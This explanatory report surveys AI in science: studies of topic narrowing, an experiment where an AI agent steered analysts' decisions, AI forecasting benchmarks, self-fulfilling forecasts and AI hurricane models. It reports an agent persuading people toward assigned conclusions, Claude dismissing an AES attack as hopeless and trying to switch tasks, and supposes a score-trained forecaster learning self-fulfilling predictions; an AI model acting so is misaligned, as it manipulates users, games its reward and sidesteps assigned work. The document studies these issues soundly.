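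### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

Anthropic's agents could search for enzymes because biologists had already collected billions of sequences. AI has less to work with in subjects that have less data. If scientists choose topics partly for how well AI can handle them, they could produce more results while leaving more questions unstudied.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January). They analysed 41.3 million natural science papers, from the era of early machine learning to that of generative models. A language model identified the papers that used AI in the research. Checked against experts' labels, it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its selections that were correct with the share of AI papers it found.

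Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But taken together, the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than papers that didn't use AI.

To measure that range, the team had another language model turn each paper into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, placing papers on similar subjects close together. Papers on one protein would form a tight cluster, while papers on proteins, glaciers and magnets would spread out. The team then took samples of AI and non-AI papers and compared how much of the space each covered. The samples were the same size because a larger one would tend to cover more of the space anyway.

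Hao and colleagues also found that papers building on the same earlier work cited one another 22% less when that work had used AI. Later researchers seemed to build on the same popular result without responding much to each other. The team concludes that AI is drawing research towards data-rich areas and automating established fields more than it opens new ones.

The study can't show that AI caused all this, because scientists weren't assigned at random to use it. Adopters may already have more money, larger teams or more ambition. Prolific authors also have more chances to be counted as users. If 5% of all papers used AI at random, an author of two papers would have about a 10% chance of having used it at least once, and an author of twenty would have a 64% chance. Renault and colleagues found a related problem in the research on LLMs and output. The threefold difference in output is therefore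 a poor estimate of what a particular scientist would gain from AI.

AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without science as a whole having narrowed. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year on 100 topics, and AI lets its members add 500 more, all on the 60 topics with the most data. Every topic still gets at least as many papers as before. If the same 500 papers came from people who had abandoned the other 40 topics, those topics would have lost researchers. A comparison of AI papers with other papers could look much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow individual scientists or departments and see what they stopped studying after they adopted AI.

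Shared vocabulary might also explain part of the 4.63%. A paper that applies neural networks to glaciers and one that applies them to proteins use some of the same technical terms, which could bring their points closer together despite their very different subjects. Most of the papers predate agents that can work alone for days, so the effect measured for older tools may not hold for newer ones.

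Still, the incentives that Hao and colleagues describe are plausible. A young scientist gains a lot from more papers and citations, and loses almost nothing if a distant topic goes unstudied. A small narrowing of research topics that suits nearly everyone involved could continue for a long time.

### Illusions of understanding

Narrowing is easier to correct if scientists notice it, but the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett doubt that they will. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024), the two argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more but understand less.

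Messeri and Crockett start from scientists' hopes that AI will read more papers than a person can, substitute for data that are hard to collect, find patterns in enormous datasets, and judge research more impartially than human reviewers. In each role, AI seems to make up for a human limit, such as lack of time or bias, which makes it tempting to trust. They then draw on psychological research showing that people confuse what others know with what they know themselves. For example, someone with access to an expert's explanation may feel that they understand the subject better than they do. A scientist with a capable AI system could easily make the same mistake.

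Messeri and Crockett expect this to produce several illusions. Scientists may think they can explain something because a model predicts it accurately. They may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. They may also treat AI as having no point of view, although it carries the assumptions of its developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett also fear that if most of a field relies on the same tools, it will become a monoculture. Research would be efficient, but shared errors would be hard to see because few people would be working differently.

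The argument is a warning, not a measured result, and Hardwig's work contains an obvious reply to it. Scientists have always used results and instruments they don't fully understand, and science would achieve much less if they stopped. This dependence involves an illusion only when people misjudge how much they understand. Alpöge, for example, was open about the gaps in his understanding of the computer-checked Riemann proof. A fluent explanation may hide such gaps, which an unreadable proof makes obvious.

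An Anthropic experiment from October 2026 suggests that this can happen to experts. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* ("Analysts made the decision an AI agent was pushing them towards in 86% of cases"), 50 professional data analysts used a Claude agent to advise an imaginary farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. Each analyst made four choices, each between two defensible methods, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A hidden coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for, and the agent was not allowed to mislead.

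The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when about 50% would be expected without its influence. When they had already stated a view and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60% of cases. When later asked to explain their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes word for word, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. Anthropic had deliberately made the agent's preferences strong, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use. The analysts who worked with AI also finished faster and made fewer serious errors, a benefit to weigh against the lost independence.

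The result also shows how a monoculture could form without anyone choosing badly. Two analysts who each pick between the two methods at random will differ half the time. If both use an agent that favours one method, and each chooses that method 86% of the time, they will differ only 24% of the time. Readers might take their agreement for independent confirmation, although much of it came from the shared agent.

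But AI can also widen a search. Yoon and colleagues point out that conventional software for exploring genetic databases sorts sequences by features that researchers chose beforehand, so it misses other anomalies. People can spot those anomalies but can't read billions of sequences. An agent that examines the DNA directly can look for both the chosen features and other anomalies. The older method might have missed the repeats beside the enzyme gene, for example. Finkelstein likewise thinks AI is useful because it can quickly explore a very large number of dead ends, including ones that would bore a student.

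How widely AI searches depends partly on what people ask of it. Before Claude improved the attack on AES, it ended its early runs by saying that the cipher was too well studied to yield anything easy. It began to make progress after a researcher wrote that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Later it tried to switch to a different cipher, and the researcher told it not to. Claude had started with roughly the opinion a well-read cryptographer might hold, and a person had to push it to test that opinion. If scientists let AI choose its own problems, it may pass over those that the literature describes as hopeless.

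Anthropic's next biology project studied vaults, hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures that scientists discovered in rat cells in 1986 and whose function is still unknown. With Claude's help, researchers searched 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found them in 29 major groups of bacteria, in four groups of archaea (another kind of single-celled organism) and in viruses that infect bacteria, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). To check the results in the laboratory, they put candidate genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen yielded protein they could purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles.

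Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas told *Science* that the search result was unsurprising, because earlier work had hinted at vault proteins in bacteria and viruses. He saw the laboratory confirmation as the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found the work exciting but couldn't say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money. A university laboratory with the same question might not have been able to afford the search or the experiments, so AI may open up mainly the neglected topics that AI companies choose to fund.

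## AI forecasters measured against human forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on questions about the next few months. Researchers can compare AI with people directly, even on messy questions about politics or business, because a forecast comes with a date by which events should settle it. Biologists, by contrast, may take years to establish what Anthropic's enzyme system does.

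These comparisons concern judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the chance of an event by weighing the available evidence, such as news, past cases and expert opinion. A weather model, by contrast, calculates forecasts from measurements of the atmosphere. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date.

AI forecasters are measured against superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

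### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For *N* questions, with forecasts *f* and outcomes *o*, the score is:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In this invented example, Anna is cautious and Ben is bold:

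| Question | Outcome | Anna | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the strike end by Friday? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will the minister resign this month? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Will the merger close this month? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.163** | | **0.272** |

Ben was closer on two of the three questions but did worse overall, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. He would have done better by answering 50% every time.

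Three questions are far too few to show which forecaster is better. With hundreds of questions, researchers can also measure calibration, for example by checking whether events that a forecaster gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster might say 80% on a third of days and 5% on the rest, and it might rain at those rates. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better (lower) score of about 0.085, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

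The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event's real probability is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term comes from the event's own randomness, which no forecast can reduce. The second is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and it is zero when the forecaster says *p*.

### How an AI forecaster works

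Most AI forecasters are built around ordinary LLMs, with software that collects evidence and combines the answers. Cassi AI's system is one of the most accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that the system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another LLM examines their reasoning before producing the final forecast.

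The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes the instructions for its own, simpler bots. An LLM receives the question, the exact rules for settling it, and a summary of the news. It has to state how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed, then describe one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes. Metaculus also tells it that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

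An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so developers often run it several times. If five runs give 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 90%, the mean is 40% and the median is 30%. Using the median keeps one strange run from distorting the result.

The last step is to correct the calibration. If events that a system forecast at 90% have happened only 75% of the time, its developers can lower its later forecasts. Averages of several forecasts often need the opposite correction. When each forecaster has only part of the evidence, the individual forecasts and their average stay fairly close to 50%, although the combined evidence would justify more confidence. One remedy is to square the odds, which turns 70% into about 84%. Developers have to fit such corrections on one set of questions and test them on another, or they may only be fitting chance results in the first set.

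AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an LLM can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. The forecaster used to think AI's weak judgement would hold it back, but now believes people rely on judgement partly because they lack time for a full analysis. He still finds that the agents are sometimes overconfident and misapply probability.

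### Keeping the answers out of the test

The quickest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened, since the answers are available at once. Developers routinely do this to improve their systems. They give an LLM information from before the events, change its instructions, and see whether its forecasts get better. Human forecasters can't be retested on the same events in this way because they remember the outcomes.

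But the answers can leak into such a test. A model may have seen the outcome in training or may find it while searching. Suppose a news site published a story about a merger in March and added a line in May saying the deal had collapsed. A search limited to March could still return the updated page, and the model would appear to have foreseen the collapse. Even infrequent leaks can matter, because a system with a Brier score of 0.10 would improve to 0.08 if it knew a fifth of the answers.

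Halawi and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024, when they built one of the first LLM forecasters to approach the accuracy of a human crowd. According to Forethought, they let their system search only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web. Schoenegger and colleagues reported the same year that the combined forecasts of several LLMs could rival those of a human crowd. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date and superforecasters are harder to beat than a crowd.

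Tests on past events can also leak information in subtler ways. When FutureSearch tested Claude Opus 5 on such events, it found no sign in a sample of the model's searches that the model had information about the outcomes. But the model's training had ended closer to the events than other models' training had, so it had more background information and could search more precisely. This gave it an advantage in the test but doesn't show that it reasons better.

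Live tests avoid these problems because forecasters have to submit their predictions before anyone knows the answer. Metaculus (2026) points out that an outcome that doesn't exist yet can't be in the training data. But live tests are slow. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's live test, adds a system to its main ranking only after 50 days, and by then the system's developer may have released a better one.

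Early results can also mislead. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary list. By April only one did, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but its warning about small samples is sound.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or post probabilities. They concern unusual events more often than dataset questions do.

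The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best LLM tested had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). LLMs were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. Its later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, gave a central estimate of November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

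AI systems probably matched superforecasters by July, about four months earlier than that estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that month that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15, so the evidence that they had reached parity was weaker. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July Cassi became the first named entrant to rank above them on market questions.

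The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. To compare the two, the institute estimates how difficult each set of questions was and adjusts the scores. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures AI against human performance at a single point in the past. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

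The market questions have another weakness, because entrants receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared their scores with the score of that price. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 had done worse than the price. With 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 forecasters would seem to beat it by luck, and once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, none had reliably beaten it. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. A program that copied the price would have done about as well as either of them, so a high rank may partly reflect a system's ability to judge when to leave the price unchanged.

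### Metaculus's contests

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which people and bots answer the same questions during the same months. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions about events up to May, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. It chose ten bots for the opposing team by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

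Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the bots did worse than the Pros. The last column below converts each average score into a probability for a yes-or-no question. It shows the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the Pros had given it 60%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
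|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly closed the gap with the Pros. The spring result showed no statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). A large average difference is unlikely, since even the bottom of that range corresponds to the bots giving about 57% where the Pros gave 60%. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which helped keep the average scores close.

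*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap for the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. But when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

Ordinary models lag behind the specialised systems. In February Metaculus projected that leading models, using its standard instructions, would surpass the accuracy of its whole user community by April 2026 and that of the Pros by mid-2027. As of May they were only approaching the community's accuracy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The spring contest was the first in which none of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten, which suggests that better research and better ways of combining forecasts were improving results.

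In September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Winning a large contest takes luck as well as skill, so the team contests are better evidence. Together with ForecastBench, they are strong evidence that the best AI systems now match skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months.

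### Longer horizons

London's flood planners need forecasts for 2070, which no forecasting contest can test in time. Finnveden's essay for Forethought divides forecasts by how developers could learn to make them. For short horizons, such as what tomorrow's newspaper will report, AI can write and settle enormous numbers of questions. Models can learn directly from these questions, and can pick up rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

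For events one to twelve months away, Finnveden expects too few results to train models on directly. Developers could still find out which kinds of reasoning work best and teach models to use them. Beyond a year, there would be almost no results to learn from, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves. He therefore wants researchers to test kinds of argument on questions that will be resolved within a year. The lessons should, in his view, be simple enough for people to understand, so that they can judge whether the lessons still apply over longer periods.

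A good record on short-range questions may be weak evidence of long-range skill, because a bias towards the status quo can barely affect monthly forecasts yet cause large errors over a decade. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling each month, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%. On a one-month question, this mistake adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, too little for any realistic contest to detect. Over ten years, the real chance that the government falls is 91%, but the forecaster's monthly estimate implies 70%. The mistake now adds about 0.045, roughly 450 times as much.

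Finnveden suggests testing long-range forecasts by training a capable model only on old data. A model trained on nothing from the last 30 years could forecast that period, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. They could then use the model to test different methods of reasoning, as developers now do with last month's news.

This is hard to do because someone would have to date a vast amount of text, and web pages change without notice. Training a model on all its text in chronological order would produce a version of the model for each year, but it might make the model less capable, and the developer would have to commit to this order before an expensive training run. There is too little text from 100 or more years ago, so going back that far would require developers to use AI to write artificial training material. That material might contain hints about later events, because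 the AI writing it would have been trained on text about them.

Even a perfect model of this kind could be tested against only one history. A model that failed to foresee the spread of the internet might get hundreds of questions about the past 30 years wrong for that one reason, so a thousand such questions would not be a thousand independent tests.

### The missed Riemann forecast

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how forecasters can fail when a field changes quickly. In November 2025, 21 forecasters on a Metaculus question about the Millennium Prize problems gave a median date of December 2059 for Riemann. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces a Metaculus chart from just before the announcement and notes that its projection was still in the 2040s in July. By November it was about 2035. Many forecasters don't update their forecasts often,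 so the most attentive ones probably expected a proof somewhat sooner, though not that month.

Estimates on other platforms were similar or slightly shorter. In June 2026, users of the prediction site Manifold gave a 42% chance that AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis before 2035, according to Coinrithm. In February, the 16 traders in a smaller Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave about a 25% chance of a proof of any kind. Terence Tao did no better, suggesting about 2050 a month before the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

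AI forecasters also failed to predict the Riemann proof. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Asked about a 40-day window, Claude gave the proof a 0.05% chance and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that the question was itself a clue, since someone might have asked it because a proof already existed.

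The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very low probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of 5% receives a penalty of 0.90 and a forecast of 0.05% receives 1.00, although the second forecast gave the event a hundredth of the probability. Metaculus's logarithmic score penalises the second forecast much more heavily, which makes it a better guide when rare events matter.

One miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in February 2026 expected AI to beat ForecastBench's human benchmark by 2028, and superforecasters were the most optimistic group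 surveyed. AI had probably reached parity by July 2026.

Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that this may be one large mistake about AI between 2022 and 2026 that showed up in many questions. Others suspect a flaw in the usual method, which is to start from historical frequencies and adjust slightly. That works in most fields, but it will keep predicting advances too late if progress keeps speeding up. The movement of the Riemann date supports the second view a little. Good forecasters should revise as often in one direction as in the other, because they should already have made any revision they can predict.

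Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within a week of the proof, the price of a bet that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. thezvi considered this an overreaction but also thought 5% had been too low.

### When forecasters share errors

Averaging many forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel out. It works much less well when everyone makes the same error. Suppose each of *n* forecasters has errors with variance *s*², a measure of their typical size, and any two forecasters' errors have correlation *r*. Adding up the errors gives *n* individual terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

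*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If 100 forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, their average forecast has an error variance of 0.11*s*², where *s*² is the error variance of a single forecaster. That is about as accurate as the average of nine independent forecasters. If the correlation is 0.6, the variance is 0.60*s*², and the average is less accurate than that of two independent forecasters. Adding thousands more forecasters would barely reduce the variance, because it can't fall below *rs*², where *r* is the correlation.

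AI forecasters often share a few underlying models and may read the same news, whereas human forecasters differ in their jobs, languages and sources. The 12 best of Metaculus's own bots in spring 2026 all used the same news service, AskNews. The developer of the best open-source bot in that spring's contest included the model Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models.

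Metaculus's results show that adding bots to a team soon stops improving its score. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Correlation between the bots contributed to this, but so did the many weak bots in the larger teams.

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a combined forecast if their errors are different. If two AI systems each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.80. Replacing one system with a person whose error variance is 1.3, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the remaining system's, lowers the variance of the average to 0.63. So human forecasters could remain useful for some time after individual AI systems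 become more accurate than they are.

Shared errors matter more for a society than for one user. If a ministry, a bank and a newspaper each ask the same AI forecaster about a risk and get 15%, they may seem to have three independent estimates when they have one. Trust lock-in would make this worse by keeping them all on that tool after better ones appeared.

Prediction market prices used to be independent of AI forecasts, but they are becoming less so. AI systems use market prices when they forecast, and their owners bet on the results, which moves the prices. If a price and an AI forecast agree, each may partly reflect the other.

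### Who acts on AI forecasts

The simplest way to use a good forecast is to bet on it. FutureSearch's AI earned 6% on a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and because it was picked out for being so high, it is weak evidence of what a typical user could earn.

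Astral Codex Ten says that it is difficult to get politicians to take forecasts seriously, but easy to persuade people who fund and work on AI safety. Part of the problem used to be that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars. Finnveden thinks that good forecasting methods also gave outsiders too little advantage to displace experienced professionals, and that the professionals were slow to change their habits. AI forecasters need much less time and money, and they can explain their reasoning at any length. These explanations may help officials find mistakes, but Anthropic's experiment with data analysts suggests that they could also persuade officials too easily.

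Accurate forecasts may not be the ones officials need. *Telling the Future* suggests that the real challenge may be working out how to use forecasts. A minister who learns of a 30% chance of a recession still doesn't know what to do. It would be more useful to know the chance of a recession if taxes rise and the chance if they don't. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test.

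A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead. For example, floods may be more likely in towns that raise their defences, because those are the towns where the water is rising. An official who took this as evidence against flood walls would be seriously mistaken. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can rerun a country's history, so success in the game will be only indirect evidence about real policies.

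### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change the event it describes if enough people act on it. A bank run is the standard example. Banks lend out most of their customers' money, so a forecast that a healthy bank will fail can cause it to fail if too many customers respond by withdrawing at once.

Suppose a bank has a 4% chance of failing this month. Its customers ignore any published forecast of 10% or less, but if they see a higher one, so many withdraw their money that the chance of failure rises to 98%. A forecaster who publishes 4% will be right, and the bank will probably survive. If the forecaster mistakenly publishes 20%, the bank will almost certainly fail, and people may conclude that the warning was too mild.

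A forecaster who publishes 98% will also be right, because the forecast causes the run. The expected Brier score is 0.038 for publishing 4% and 0.020 for publishing 98%, so the forecast that destroys the bank gets the better score. If developers trained an AI system only to improve its score, and its forecasts were influential enough, it could learn to favor self-fulfilling predictions. Current contests give little opportunity for this, because few outcomes depend on what a bot predicts.

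AI could make such effects more common. A worried customer can already ask a chatbot whether a bank is safe. If millions of customers use the same model, they may all get the same number on the same morning, and the forecast would then act like a public announcement even though it was never published.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose another bank has a 30% chance of failing, and a loan from the central bank would cut that to 1%, but the central bank will lend only if the published forecast is above 10%. No published forecast can then be accurate, because any number above 10% brings the loan and is too high, while any number at or below 10% brings no loan and is too low.

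The forecaster could give the number to the central bank privately, which would also avoid alarming customers, but the public would then find it harder to check the forecaster's record. Another solution is to publish two conditional forecasts, 30% without the loan and 1% with it. Both can be right, though people will be able to compare only one with what happens.

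## Hurricane forecasting: a public agency that relies on AI models

Unlike a forecast of a bank run, a hurricane forecast can't change the event it predicts, though it can change how many people get hurt. Within days, people can check the forecast against the storm's actual path. In June 2025 the National Hurricane Center, the US agency that issues hurricane forecasts and warnings, began using AI models in its daily work. One of them, from Google DeepMind, has since predicted storms' paths better than any other single model and usually better than the Center's forecasters.

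### Two ways to calculate the weather

Conventional weather models use the physics of how air moves and heat flows. They start with the current temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, measured by satellites, aircraft and ground stations. They then solve equations to calculate the conditions a short time later, and repeat the calculation until they reach the forecast date. A run can involve billions of equations, according to WLRN's *‘Big leap forward’* (2025), and takes hours on a supercomputer.

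An AI weather model starts from the same kind of snapshot, but instead of solving the equations, it learns from decades of past weather data how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. Most of this data is reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between observations. According to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, DeepMind's model moves forward six hours at a time on a grid with points about 28 km apart, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. The whole forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

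NOAA, the Center's parent agency, estimates that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics version, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Training takes additional computing, but developers train each version once, not for every forecast.

Forecasters used to need two kinds of physics model for hurricanes. Large air currents steer a storm, so coarse global models predict its path well. Its strength depends on small-scale processes near its core, which only detailed local models capture. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single model that predicts both. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the recorded paths and strengths of nearly 5,000 storms. The model uses a coarse grid, although meteorologists had assumed that good forecasts of strength required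 a very fine one, and Google DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand why this works.

### A thousand versions of a storm

Small differences in today's weather can send a hurricane to a different coast. Forecasters therefore run a model many times with slight variations, and call the set of results an ensemble. If 300 of 1,000 runs bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the town's estimated chance of those winds is 30%. DeepMind's model produced 50 versions of each storm in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026.

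Having more runs helps most with unlikely disasters. Suppose a storm has a 1% chance of turning towards a city, and the model represents that chance correctly. With 50 runs, there is a 60% chance that none will show the turn. With 1,000 runs, about ten should show it, and the chance that none will is about one in 23,000. But extra runs can't correct a fault they all share. If the model wrongly gives the turn a one-in-10,000 chance, all 1,000 runs will probably miss it.

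### The scores

Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in August 2026 that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company compares this gain to a decade of ordinary progress. The researchers measured the gain on storms from 2023 and 2024. Tests on past events can make a model look better than it is, so its results in live use are more convincing.

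*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the Center's own scores for 2025. The table shows the average distance, in nautical miles (1.85 km each), between a storm's predicted and actual positions.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
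| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's three-day error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller than the official one, but its five-day forecasts there were no more accurate than the official ones. In the Pacific, its advantage was largest at four and five days. The five-day figures cover only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same few storms, so the difference between the oceans may be partly due to chance. DeepMind's forecasts of wind strength were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate in the Pacific.

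Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so the Center also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline. The baseline for a storm's path uses only the storm's current motion and what past storms have done. If *b* is the baseline's error and *f* is the forecast's, then:

skill = 100 × (*b* − *f*) / *b*

For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, the baseline's error was 293.5 nautical miles, so the official forecast had a skill of 72% and DeepMind's had 77%. Skill can rise even when errors grow, as long as the baseline's errors grow more. In 2025, the official five-day errors for wind strength in the Atlantic were 50% larger than the average of the previous five years. The baseline's errors were 90% larger because so many storms strengthened suddenly, so the forecasters' skill rose from 32% to 46%.

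The model's best-known success was forecasting Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, which Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) calls the strongest storm ever to hit Jamaica. According to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), DeepMind's forecasts made the Center unusually confident, about three days before landfall, that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. The main American physics model wrongly predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching the island. Both the Center and Google DeepMind have warned against judging the model by one storm.

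The Center has not yet published its scores for 2026; those for 2025 came out the following March. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Miami television station, reported interim scores in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, had calculated them for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storms' paths had errors as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. Its forecasts of wind strength were about as accurate as the official ones, and a blend of several models was the most accurate.

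The 30% may not apply to the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only one Atlantic hurricane all year, while the Pacific was unusually busy. DeepMind's five-day lead in 2025 was also in the Pacific. Its model did well on the Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, in October. Conventional models at first predicted that Isaias would head for south-eastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's correctly predicted that it would reach the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

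### How forecasters use the model

The Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours. Forecasters start work on the midday forecast at 12:00 Greenwich time and release it at 15:00. The main American physics model doesn't finish its midday run until about 16:00, so forecasters use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. AI models run much faster, but they still can't start until a snapshot of the atmosphere is ready.

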